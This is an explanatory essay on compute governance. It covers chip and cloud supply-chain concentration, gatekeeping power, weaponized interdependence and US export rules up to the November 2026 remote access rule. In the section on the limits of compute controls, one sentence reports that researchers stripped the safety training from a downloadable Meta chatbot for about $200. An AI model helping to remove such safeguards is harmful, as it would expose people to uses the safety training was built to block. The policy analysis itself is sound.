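# Do compute chokepoints shift power to chipmakers, cloud providers and the states that control them?

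## The idea of governing AI through its chips

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Nearly all the compute behind the most capable systems comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and very few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. Compute governance is the attempt to influence AI through this concentrated supply of chips. A government, or a company acting on its orders, tracks the chips, steers them towards some users or withholds them from others. Some of this already happens. The United States prohibited sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations in October 2022, and several governments pay for national computing centres.

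*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities, makes a detailed case for going further. Part of the appeal is the prospect of some control over dangerous AI without mass surveillance of individuals. Even if chip controls achieve this, they may still change which companies and states hold power over everyone else's access to AI.

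### From design to rented access

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia is the leading designer, AMD sells competing chips, and Broadcom designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Designers rely on specialised software and on reusable blocks of circuitry licensed from other firms. Most do not own a factory, although *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Intel does.

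Making a chip from its design requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto thin silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival cannot appear quickly. ASML's customers include foundries, which manufacture chips that other firms design. The research group Epoch AI reports that one foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua write in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) that an advanced plant costs around $10 billion and takes several years to build.

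The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. A further step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one unit. These steps matter to a regulator because they distinguish AI chips from other chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging serve AI almost exclusively, whereas advanced wafers also go into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Memory is also the tighter constraint. All three makers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, would identify today's AI chips by their large memory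 capacity and their circuits for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of a neural network's computation, though its notes acknowledge that designs will change.

Manufacturers then mount the finished chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks, and an operator installs the racks in a data centre with its own power, cooling and networking. Chips account for more than half the capital cost of an AI data centre, according to the industry's own figures in Electronics360's *SIA* (2026).

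Most AI developers rent this hardware from a cloud provider, usually a hyperscaler (a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that owns very large data centres and rents out capacity in them). The customer sends instructions over a network, and the provider bills by the chip-hour and can end the connection.

### Four properties and three uses

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI.

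Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling, and a large data centre needs permits, a power supply and up to several billion dollars. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph of a building does not reveal which computations run there. A regulator needs the owner to report that information.

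Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. Published algorithms lack this property, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. A chip that one person is using is also unavailable to others, whereas any number of people can copy a data set.

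Compute is easier to measure than talent, which has no standard unit. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain, which leaves a regulator few places to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that AI chips depend on fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Under the treaty proposal, monitoring would start with memory production and processor fabrication and follow the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. The proposal includes the caveat that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

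Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and none of the other ingredients high on any. These ratings are judgements, not measurements.

They then describe three things a government could do with compute, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI. Cloud providers could report very large jobs, or a registry could follow each chip by a unique identifier from factory to data centre. Allocation means changing who gets compute, for instance by subsidising universities, denying chips to a rival country, or limiting how many chips the industry may produce in a year. A state-run reserve and a joint international project are more ambitious versions. Enforcement means using compute to stop or punish a breach of the rules. A regulator might order a cloud provider to cut off a developer. More speculatively, a chip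 might carry a digital certificate that a regulator has to renew, and slow down or stop once the certificate expires. Another design would let a large training run start only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

The paper describes the on-chip methods as highly speculative, and its authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable. The three uses also require different amounts of power. Visibility requires only information, whereas allocation and enforcement require someone who can refuse access to compute.

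### Unregulated AI and preventive surveillance

One alternative is to leave AI alone, or to regulate only what people do with it. The policy analyst Adam Thierer and other critics see this freedom as a main reason digital technology has added so much to economic growth. Sastry and colleagues reply that some harms, such as help with designing a pathogen, are too large to compensate for afterwards, and that rules on use alone would miss them. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively little hardware, so a regulator cannot find every copy, and a model used in an apparently harmless setting can have effects far outside it. They conclude that regulators must also oversee the development of the most capable models, which is the stage that needs the most compute.

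The opposite approach is to watch everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery.

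He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

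Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds each only partly effective. Punishment does not deter the few who want destruction, persuasion would have to reach nearly all of them, and others will rediscover whatever is kept secret. That leaves policing that intervenes before the act as the remedy for a weapon that anybody can make. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers respond to whatever looks suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

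He does not recommend building it. He warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and he does not judge whether it would be good on balance. The paper argues that a general capacity to survive black balls would require mass surveillance, but he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

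Where rival states have strong incentives to use a destructive technology, he looks to global governance rather than surveillance of individuals, and he names AI as a possible case. He allows that, for this narrow purpose, the dominance of a single superpower would in theory be enough. His general remedy therefore concentrates power over states as well as over citizens.

Bostrom's paper also suggests a measure similar to chip control. For some threats, governments could restrict access to materials and instruments. For example, they could have a small number of closely monitored providers offer DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Cloud providers that screen their customers would do the same for compute. Bostrom adds that this approach is useless once the ingredients are as widely available as glass and batteries. The middle path therefore works only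 while dangerous AI requires scarce chips.

Compute controls may not work against some dangers. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. They also cite researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from a Meta chatbot whose weights anyone could download. These controls mainly affect developers of the largest general models, and better algorithms let others reach a given level of ability with less compute each year.

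### Why chip controls might spare individuals

The argument that ordinary people would notice little depends on how few chips the rules would cover. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and under 1 per cent of the most advanced ones. Rules that apply only to these chips would not affect phones, laptops or games consoles.

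Cost also keeps individuals outside the rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. It also directed the Commerce Department to require identity checks on foreign customers renting that much compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that this much compute would cost at least $100 million, beyond the means of any individual, university laboratory or start-up. But their footnote prices a run of only 2 × 10^25 operations, the estimate for GPT-4 and a fifth of the threshold, assuming H100 chips at 30 per cent utilisation and $5.60 an hour. On the same assumptions, a run at the threshold would have cost a little over $500 million.

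Both figures describe one moment. The four main designers of AI chips took about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. That share measures factory capacity rather than the number of chips, so it does not contradict the figure for 2022, but it does mean that AI chips no longer take up a negligible part of the most advanced plants' capacity. A threshold fixed in operations also becomes cheaper to reach as chips improve. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022 performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar as its flagship of 2016. Sastry and colleagues accept that a determined actor might one day link many gaming chips together, which would reopen the question of whether consumer hardware needs governing.

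The argument also concerns privacy, with little attention to access. A researcher in a country that cannot buy advanced chips is worse off even if nobody is monitoring her. Governments target whole countries and organisations partly because they cannot reliably see how a chip is used after its sale. Sastry and colleagues list the loss of harmless research among the drawbacks.

### Gatekeeping power

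The same paper warns that compute governance could "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes", because giving central authorities more power over compute centralises control of an increasingly important economic and political resource. Companies might capture the regulator and use state power for their own ends. Governments might suppress dissent, deepen existing inequalities or make bad economic decisions. A remote switch in every chip would attract attackers, as would a central store of information about who is computing what. Public credits for renting compute can strengthen the largest cloud providers. The paper proposes guardrails, chiefly a narrow scope and legal safeguards.

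All these dangers involve gatekeeping power, the ability to refuse, delay or attach conditions to someone else's access to compute. Some of this power predates the US chip restrictions. Belfield and Hua's survey, published two months before them in August 2022, already found one maker of the most advanced lithography machines, three companies able to manufacture advanced chips, and high barriers to entry. Belfield also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which describes control over computation as "fairly widely distributed". A footnote adds that the supply chain for AI chips and large data centres is extremely concentrated, and that providers do not seem to use this power for political purposes, though perhaps they will.

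Piyush Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economist's survey of the supply chain, draws on Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a state can turn another's lopsided dependence on its trade into political power. It also draws on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state with jurisdiction over the central points of a network can deny adversaries access (the chokepoint effect) and gather information from what passes through (the panopticon effect). Allocation and enforcement correspond to the chokepoint effect, and visibility to the panopticon effect. Akimitsu adds that a higher price for a scarce input barely raises the cost of the finished product, because the input is a small share of that cost. The threat is losing the input altogether, so the power to refuse supply matters more here than the power to overcharge.

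A rule can create gatekeeping power, relocate it or use power that already exists, depending on who could refuse whom before the rule took effect. A cloud provider can already disconnect a customer, so a government order to disconnect one uses an existing ability, even if the government now makes the decision. An export licence relocates power, meaning that it changes who holds it. A chipmaker that used to choose its own customers must wait for an official's approval, so part of its power to refuse has passed to the state. A chip that stops working unless a regulator renews its certificate would create new power, because today neither the chipmaker nor its government generally has such control over a chip once the buyer has it.

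Rules can also prolong power that would otherwise fade. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls the concentration of the chip supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". It recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment so that fewer states acquire their own chip plants. At first, such controls may not give existing suppliers any new ability to refuse customers, but those customers will wait longer for an alternative.

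## How concentrated chips, chipmaking and cloud computing are

A refusal to supply compute hurts a buyer only if the buyer cannot go elsewhere, so a study of gatekeeping power usually starts by counting the alternatives. Competition authorities summarise them in a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It takes each supplier's share of the market as a fraction, squares it, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

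HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score. US competition agencies have called a market highly concentrated above 1,800 since 2023, when they lowered the threshold from 2,500. Akimitsu uses the index to compare the stages of AI production, and most of his figures are from 2025.

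### Memory and chip design worked through

Three companies make all high-bandwidth memory, and Akimitsu puts the largest share at about 57 per cent. His index of 4,174 implies that the other two hold about 22 and 21 per cent:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

That is the score of a market with 2.4 equal suppliers.

Concentration in chip design is harder to measure because it depends on who is buying. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart from a sponsored series, gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's peak speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million (about 65.5 per cent of the five companies' total), Google 976,000 (21.6 per cent), AMD 226,000 (5.0 per cent), Amazon 221,000 (4.9 per cent) and Huawei 132,000 (2.9 per cent). These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of roughly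 4,800.

But few buyers can choose among all five. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and typically offered them to others only through their cloud services. Huawei's AI chips go to Chinese companies. A European firm that wanted to own its chips at the end of 2025 was in practice choosing between Nvidia and AMD. Counting only those two, Nvidia's share is 93 per cent and the index is about 8,700. Buyers' options can change. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

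The unit is also imperfect because peak speed doesn't reflect memory or software. The inputs are estimates. Epoch AI, which uses the same unit, is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

### From lithography to packaging

*Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a background paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds that one firm reportedly holds over 80 per cent of each of three segments. ASML leads in lithography machines, TSMC in advanced chip manufacturing and Nvidia in graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use. In each of memory, cloud services and chip-design software, the three largest firms together hold over 60 per cent. The OECD did not formally define any of these markets, so the percentages are shares of supply-chain segments, which might not match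 what a competition court would call a market.

Lithography is the clearest case of concentration, because only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines. Nikon and Canon make other lithography machines. According to the OECD, TSMC had more than 60 per cent of all contract chipmaking in 2024 and about 90 per cent for the most advanced chips. Its management said that year that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) used its technology. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge production at 92 per cent, but that figure comes from 2021 research. Newer plants may reduce these shares. Intel has reportedly started large-scale production of the most advanced chips in the United States after an investment of $32 billion.

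TSMC also does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging. The OECD found little public information on packaging shares, and says the leading foundries could compete for this work in the longer term.

In the table below, the figures for lithography, gallium, packaging, memory and cloud services come from Akimitsu. The others are calculated from shares that the OECD, Voronoi and Epoch AI report.

| Stage | Largest holder | Its share | Index |
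|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | China (as a country) | 99% | 9,804 |
| Most advanced chip manufacturing | TSMC | about 90% (2024) | at least 8,100 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips, all designers | Nvidia | 65.5% | about 4,800 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Google | about 25% | 1,150 to 1,700 |
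| Cloud services | three US providers | 63% together | 1,410 |

Concentration is therefore greatest in chip factories and their inputs, and least in the services AI developers use every day. Akimitsu adds that competition law can do little about the most concentrated stages, because they are under foreign or state control.

### Who owns the computing power

Cloud revenue is an indirect measure because it covers ordinary business computing as well as AI. Epoch AI instead estimates who owns the AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of the world's total, the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chips of its own design provide almost 4 million of those,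 so it depends less on Nvidia than any other owner does.

These numbers put the index between roughly 1,150 and 1,700, below the American threshold, if all remaining owners are small. Google contributes 625 points. The other four companies share 46 per cent, which adds about 530 points if they hold equal amounts and about 1,070 if one nearly matches Google and another holds the rest.

Concentration is higher when the same owners are grouped by home country. The five companies are all American, and their combined 71% share gives an index of 5,041 (71 squared) before counting any other American owner. Akimitsu finds the same pattern among the organisations that build leading AI models. Their index is around 500 by company, but by country it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the last figure covers only part of the year. A customer whom Google turns away can try Amazon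 or Microsoft, but one whom the US government bars from American providers loses access to all of them.

Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent of the compute in Epoch AI's estimate, less than any one of the largest American owners. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to provide the millions of chips needed to close most of the gap.

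The companies that own AI chips are also often not the ones using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to their owner. This is useful for studying who controls access to compute, because the owner can end the rental, but it doesn't measure how much compute each developer has.

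### Where the chips are and whose law applies

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines which countries control AI compute by looking at where data centres are, which countries' companies run them and where their chips come from. The study covers nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. It counted 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large linked data centres, of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had equipment suited to training AI. Most countries therefore have none of these 132 regions.

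A country that hosts a data centre may not be the only state with legal authority over it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, explain that international law recognises a state's authority over its territory and also over its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. To see how far states' authority over their companies abroad could reach, Richardson and colleagues collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States.

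American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of total investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Chinese companies' projects accounted for 5 per cent of total investment and almost none of the investment in AI projects. The researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth 36 per cent of total investment. Without those projects, the American share of investment is about three quarters. The sample is also limited because it ends in the third quarter of 2024, covers China poorly and uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

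Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent gives Washington a legal claim on about three quarters of the total, but this figure is very rough because the sum mixes two different measures. A legal claim is weaker than control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and what the host country will accept.

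Third, American companies dominate chip design almost completely. By Voronoi's figures, American designers supplied 97 per cent of the computing power that the five listed companies shipped. A government can pay for a national data centre, hire a national company to run it and still depend on American chips. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and almost every other state gets access to such systems through foreign cloud services and interfaces.

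### From a large share to the power to refuse

A large market share gives a supplier gatekeeping power only if buyers lack substitutes and the supplier can tell its customers apart and refuse some of them. The index measures neither condition. It records market shares at one moment, so a monopoly that a rival could replace within a month scores the same as one that would take twenty years to replace.

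The OECD's account of barriers to entry helps explain why substitutes are hard to develop. Tools for making chips can cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, so a newcomer has to sell a great deal before it breaks even. Data centres take years to build and connect, and chip plants take longer. Chip designers also need software, and most AI programmers use CUDA, a programming environment tied to Nvidia's hardware. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia together spent almost $20 billion on research and development in 2024. The OECD does not treat high concentration as wrong in itself, since large profits can reward past innovation and encourage more.

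Customers who switch suppliers face further costs. Large buyers often sign contracts for several years with minimum volumes. Different hardware can require new firmware, cooling and power systems, and cloud providers may charge customers for moving their data out. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* adds the time needed to test and approve a new component, and the stocks a buyer holds in the meantime. It also notes that adding a second chip designer does little to reduce dependence if both designers use the same foundry. Nvidia and AMD, for example, both rely on TSMC.

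When orders exceed output, a chipmaker can choose which customers to supply first without refusing any of them. The OECD warns that firms may favour their own projects or preferred partners. It cites a British inquiry in which a delay to Nvidia deliveries in 2024 was a key reason one cloud provider expected less AI revenue for 2025.

Some buyers have bargaining power with Nvidia. Its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which draws on Nvidia's disclosures. Nvidia would lose a lot of revenue by refusing to sell to one of them, and several design chips that could replace some of Nvidia's. A university or small start-up has neither advantage, a difference that a single index for the whole market doesn't capture.

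Suppliers in the most concentrated part of the supply chain have the most difficulty singling out individual users. ASML knows each of the few chipmakers it sells to, but cutting off a foundry would hurt all of that foundry's customers, including phone makers. Nvidia can distinguish between its direct customers, but some of them build servers and resell them. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, with considerable uncertainty, that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. A cloud provider has an account, a bill and a live connection for each customer, so it can end service for one without disrupting the others.

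Cloud providers can therefore refuse customers most precisely, but those customers also have the most alternatives. A provider that refuses a customer on its own mostly sends that customer to a competitor. A government order that binds all the large providers removes those alternatives without changing any market shares. This is a stronger reason to expect power to move towards states than any figure for Nvidia or TSMC alone.

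### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states come to exploit concentrated networks. Many global networks grow unevenly, until a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state can use these hubs against others if it has effective jurisdiction over them and its institutions and norms allow it to. It can then watch others through the hubs (the panopticon effect) or cut them off (the chokepoint effect). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

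Farrell and Newman tested the theory on the internet and on SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that banks use to send each other payment messages. SWIFT illustrates both effects. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union ordered it to.

*The Compute Hierarchy*, from the think tank TRENDS, calls compute "almost a textbook case" of both effects. This is plausible for cloud computing. Customers depend on a continuing service that the provider can stop at once, and providers learn a good deal about their customers. The OECD cites a US Federal Trade Commission finding that partnerships with AI developers give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack.

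Chip sales fit the theory less well. A bank needs SWIFT for every message, so disconnection takes effect immediately. A company that is refused new chips can keep using the ones it has, so the refusal takes effect gradually, as new chips come out every year or two and the old ones fall behind. The panopticon effect is also weak. A SWIFT message includes the names of the sender and the recipient, whereas a chip seller learns who the buyer is, but the buyer may resell the chip, and the sale gives no information about the computations that will run on it.

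The jurisdiction condition is also more complicated for compute than for SWIFT, which is one organisation, though even there the United States did not have sole authority. The compute hubs are spread over several countries: ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and the leading designers and cloud providers are American. Washington can give direct orders only to the American companies. Elsewhere it needs the cooperation of allies, or a legal claim on foreign companies because they use American technology. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle use their positions too.

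The hubs are also important for different reasons. Banks join SWIFT because other banks have joined, so a rival could copy the messaging technology but would struggle to attract members. CUDA partly works the same way, since each new programmer makes it more useful to the others. ASML is important mostly because its machines are so hard to build. A state cut off from ASML must master the technology itself, because persuading other states to join it would not solve the problem. This kind of chokepoint could last longer than SWIFT's against a determined opponent, but a different way of making chips could end it.

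Each holder of a compute chokepoint needs the others. American chip designers need Asian factories, the factories need machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and ASML needs specialised parts from abroad. ASML considered one supplier, a subsidiary of the German optics firm Carl Zeiss, so important that it bought 24.9 per cent of it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls this "asymmetric interdependence", meaning that all sides depend on each other but some could bear a break better. China has leverage of its own through gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

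## How US export law reaches chips made in other countries

The United States claims legal authority over foreign companies such as TSMC, ASML or the owner of a data centre in Malaysia through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The regulations attach to products rather than companies, so once a chip is "subject to the EAR", anyone in any country who ships it onward has to comply with American rules.

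Sellers can ship most products subject to the EAR to most countries without a licence. They need one only when a further provision covers the product's destination, buyer or use.

### Origin, content and the foreign direct product rule

A product made in the United States remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes. If a German dealer sends an American-made server to Thailand, the shipment counts as a reexport. If the Thai buyer then passes it to another company in Thailand, that counts as a transfer within the country. Either step can require a US licence.

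The second route depends on American content. A foreign-made product falls under the EAR when more than 25 per cent of its value comes from American parts, software or technology that would themselves need a licence for the product's destination. This threshold, called the *de minimis* level, drops to 10 per cent for a few heavily embargoed countries such as Iran. Where the 25 per cent threshold applies, a $1 million foreign machine is covered if it contains $300,000 of such parts, but not if it contains $200,000. A manufacturer can avoid the rule by buying its parts elsewhere, unless BIS has set the threshold for that product at zero.

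The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts and never enter the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that using a machine of American design can be enough. The rule has two tests, one for how the product was made and one for where it is going or who will receive it. Few advanced chips fail the first, because the leading plants all use machines from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The US has expanded the rule mainly by broadening the second.

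### From one company to the whole world

A form of the foreign direct product rule has existed since 1959, but it mattered little to the chip industry until the United States applied it to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. TSMC kept making chips that Huawei had designed, since chips made in Taiwan generally lay outside the EAR. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign plants made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that other firms had designed, so in August BIS widened the rule to almost any chip made with American tools or software if Huawei was a party to the sale. To comply, TSMC took no new orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers, after the May rule and ended shipments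 in mid-September.

In October 2022 BIS applied the same method to a country, controlling foreign-made advanced chips going to China if their makers had used specified American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* notes that this was a major departure from earlier export controls, which had mostly dealt with weapons and the goods needed to make them, in coordination with other governments. The new controls were unilateral, aimed at one country and covered essentially commercial products.

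A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dealt with Chinese companies' foreign branches. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the revised rule required a licence for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran). The test now depended on who owned the buyer rather than where the chip was going, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counted as Chinese.

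In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added two more versions of the rule, both for the machines that make chips. One restricted the sale to China of certain foreign-made tools. The other covered almost all remaining foreign-made tools, but only for sale to listed Chinese plants. Both applied even if a tool contained only one American chip. BIS also told exporters to presume that every tool contains one, so Mondaq concludes that the new rules affect virtually all the chipmaking equipment in the world.

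The Biden administration's last step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and quotas for most other states. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. The chipmakers' trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), rejected the government's claim that the rule addressed only the starkest risks, objecting that the licensing applied to mainstream products regardless of use or cluster size.

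American allies protested too, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, and then only in part. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) stresses that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. An AI chip made in Taiwan and sold to a French company for its own use may need no licence, but it is still subject to the EAR. BIS can therefore impose new conditions on chips already installed in France without first having to claim jurisdiction over them.

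### The remote access rule of November 2026

The rules of 2022 and 2023 concerned the sale of chips. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore apparently still rent one abroad. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips as companies there built data centres to sell computing to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

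BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the American response. It appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 19 November 2026 and took effect the same day, though BIS accepts comments on it until 19 January 2027. The text calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.

Its main provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre where companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country have or will have access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. BIS will consider applications case by case.

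Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of a chip's computing power that US export rules use. It equals twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations that the chip can perform each second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers involved. (A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total.) Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these a second on 8-bit numbers:

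TPP of one H100 = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

It takes 758 H100s, or about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, to exceed the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 223 of its B300s, are enough. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

This is a small amount of computing by the standards of leading developers. At the 30 per cent utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assumed, 758 H100s would need about fourteen years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. Section 744.24 is officially meant, in part, to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, but its threshold would also cover many businesses that are far from being able to do so. One exception applies to data centres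 that provide such customers with computing only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software a shop or social network uses to rank products and posts. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

### What a data centre must know about its customers

A chip seller can't see who rents the chips after delivery, so BIS has made it harder for exporters to claim ignorance. Under a note to section 744.24, an exporter that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks. Those checks must show whether "persons" in the listed countries own or control any of the customers, even through other companies. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before it ships.

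The restriction also applies when an unrestricted customer uses the computing to train a model for a Chinese company or provide one to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). An operator may have to rewrite its contracts to learn what its customers do for their own clients. It must also add up capacity across "linked data centers", which Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that share resources and balance workloads over a network as one unit. Splitting a Chinese customer's work between two linked sites would not keep it under the threshold.

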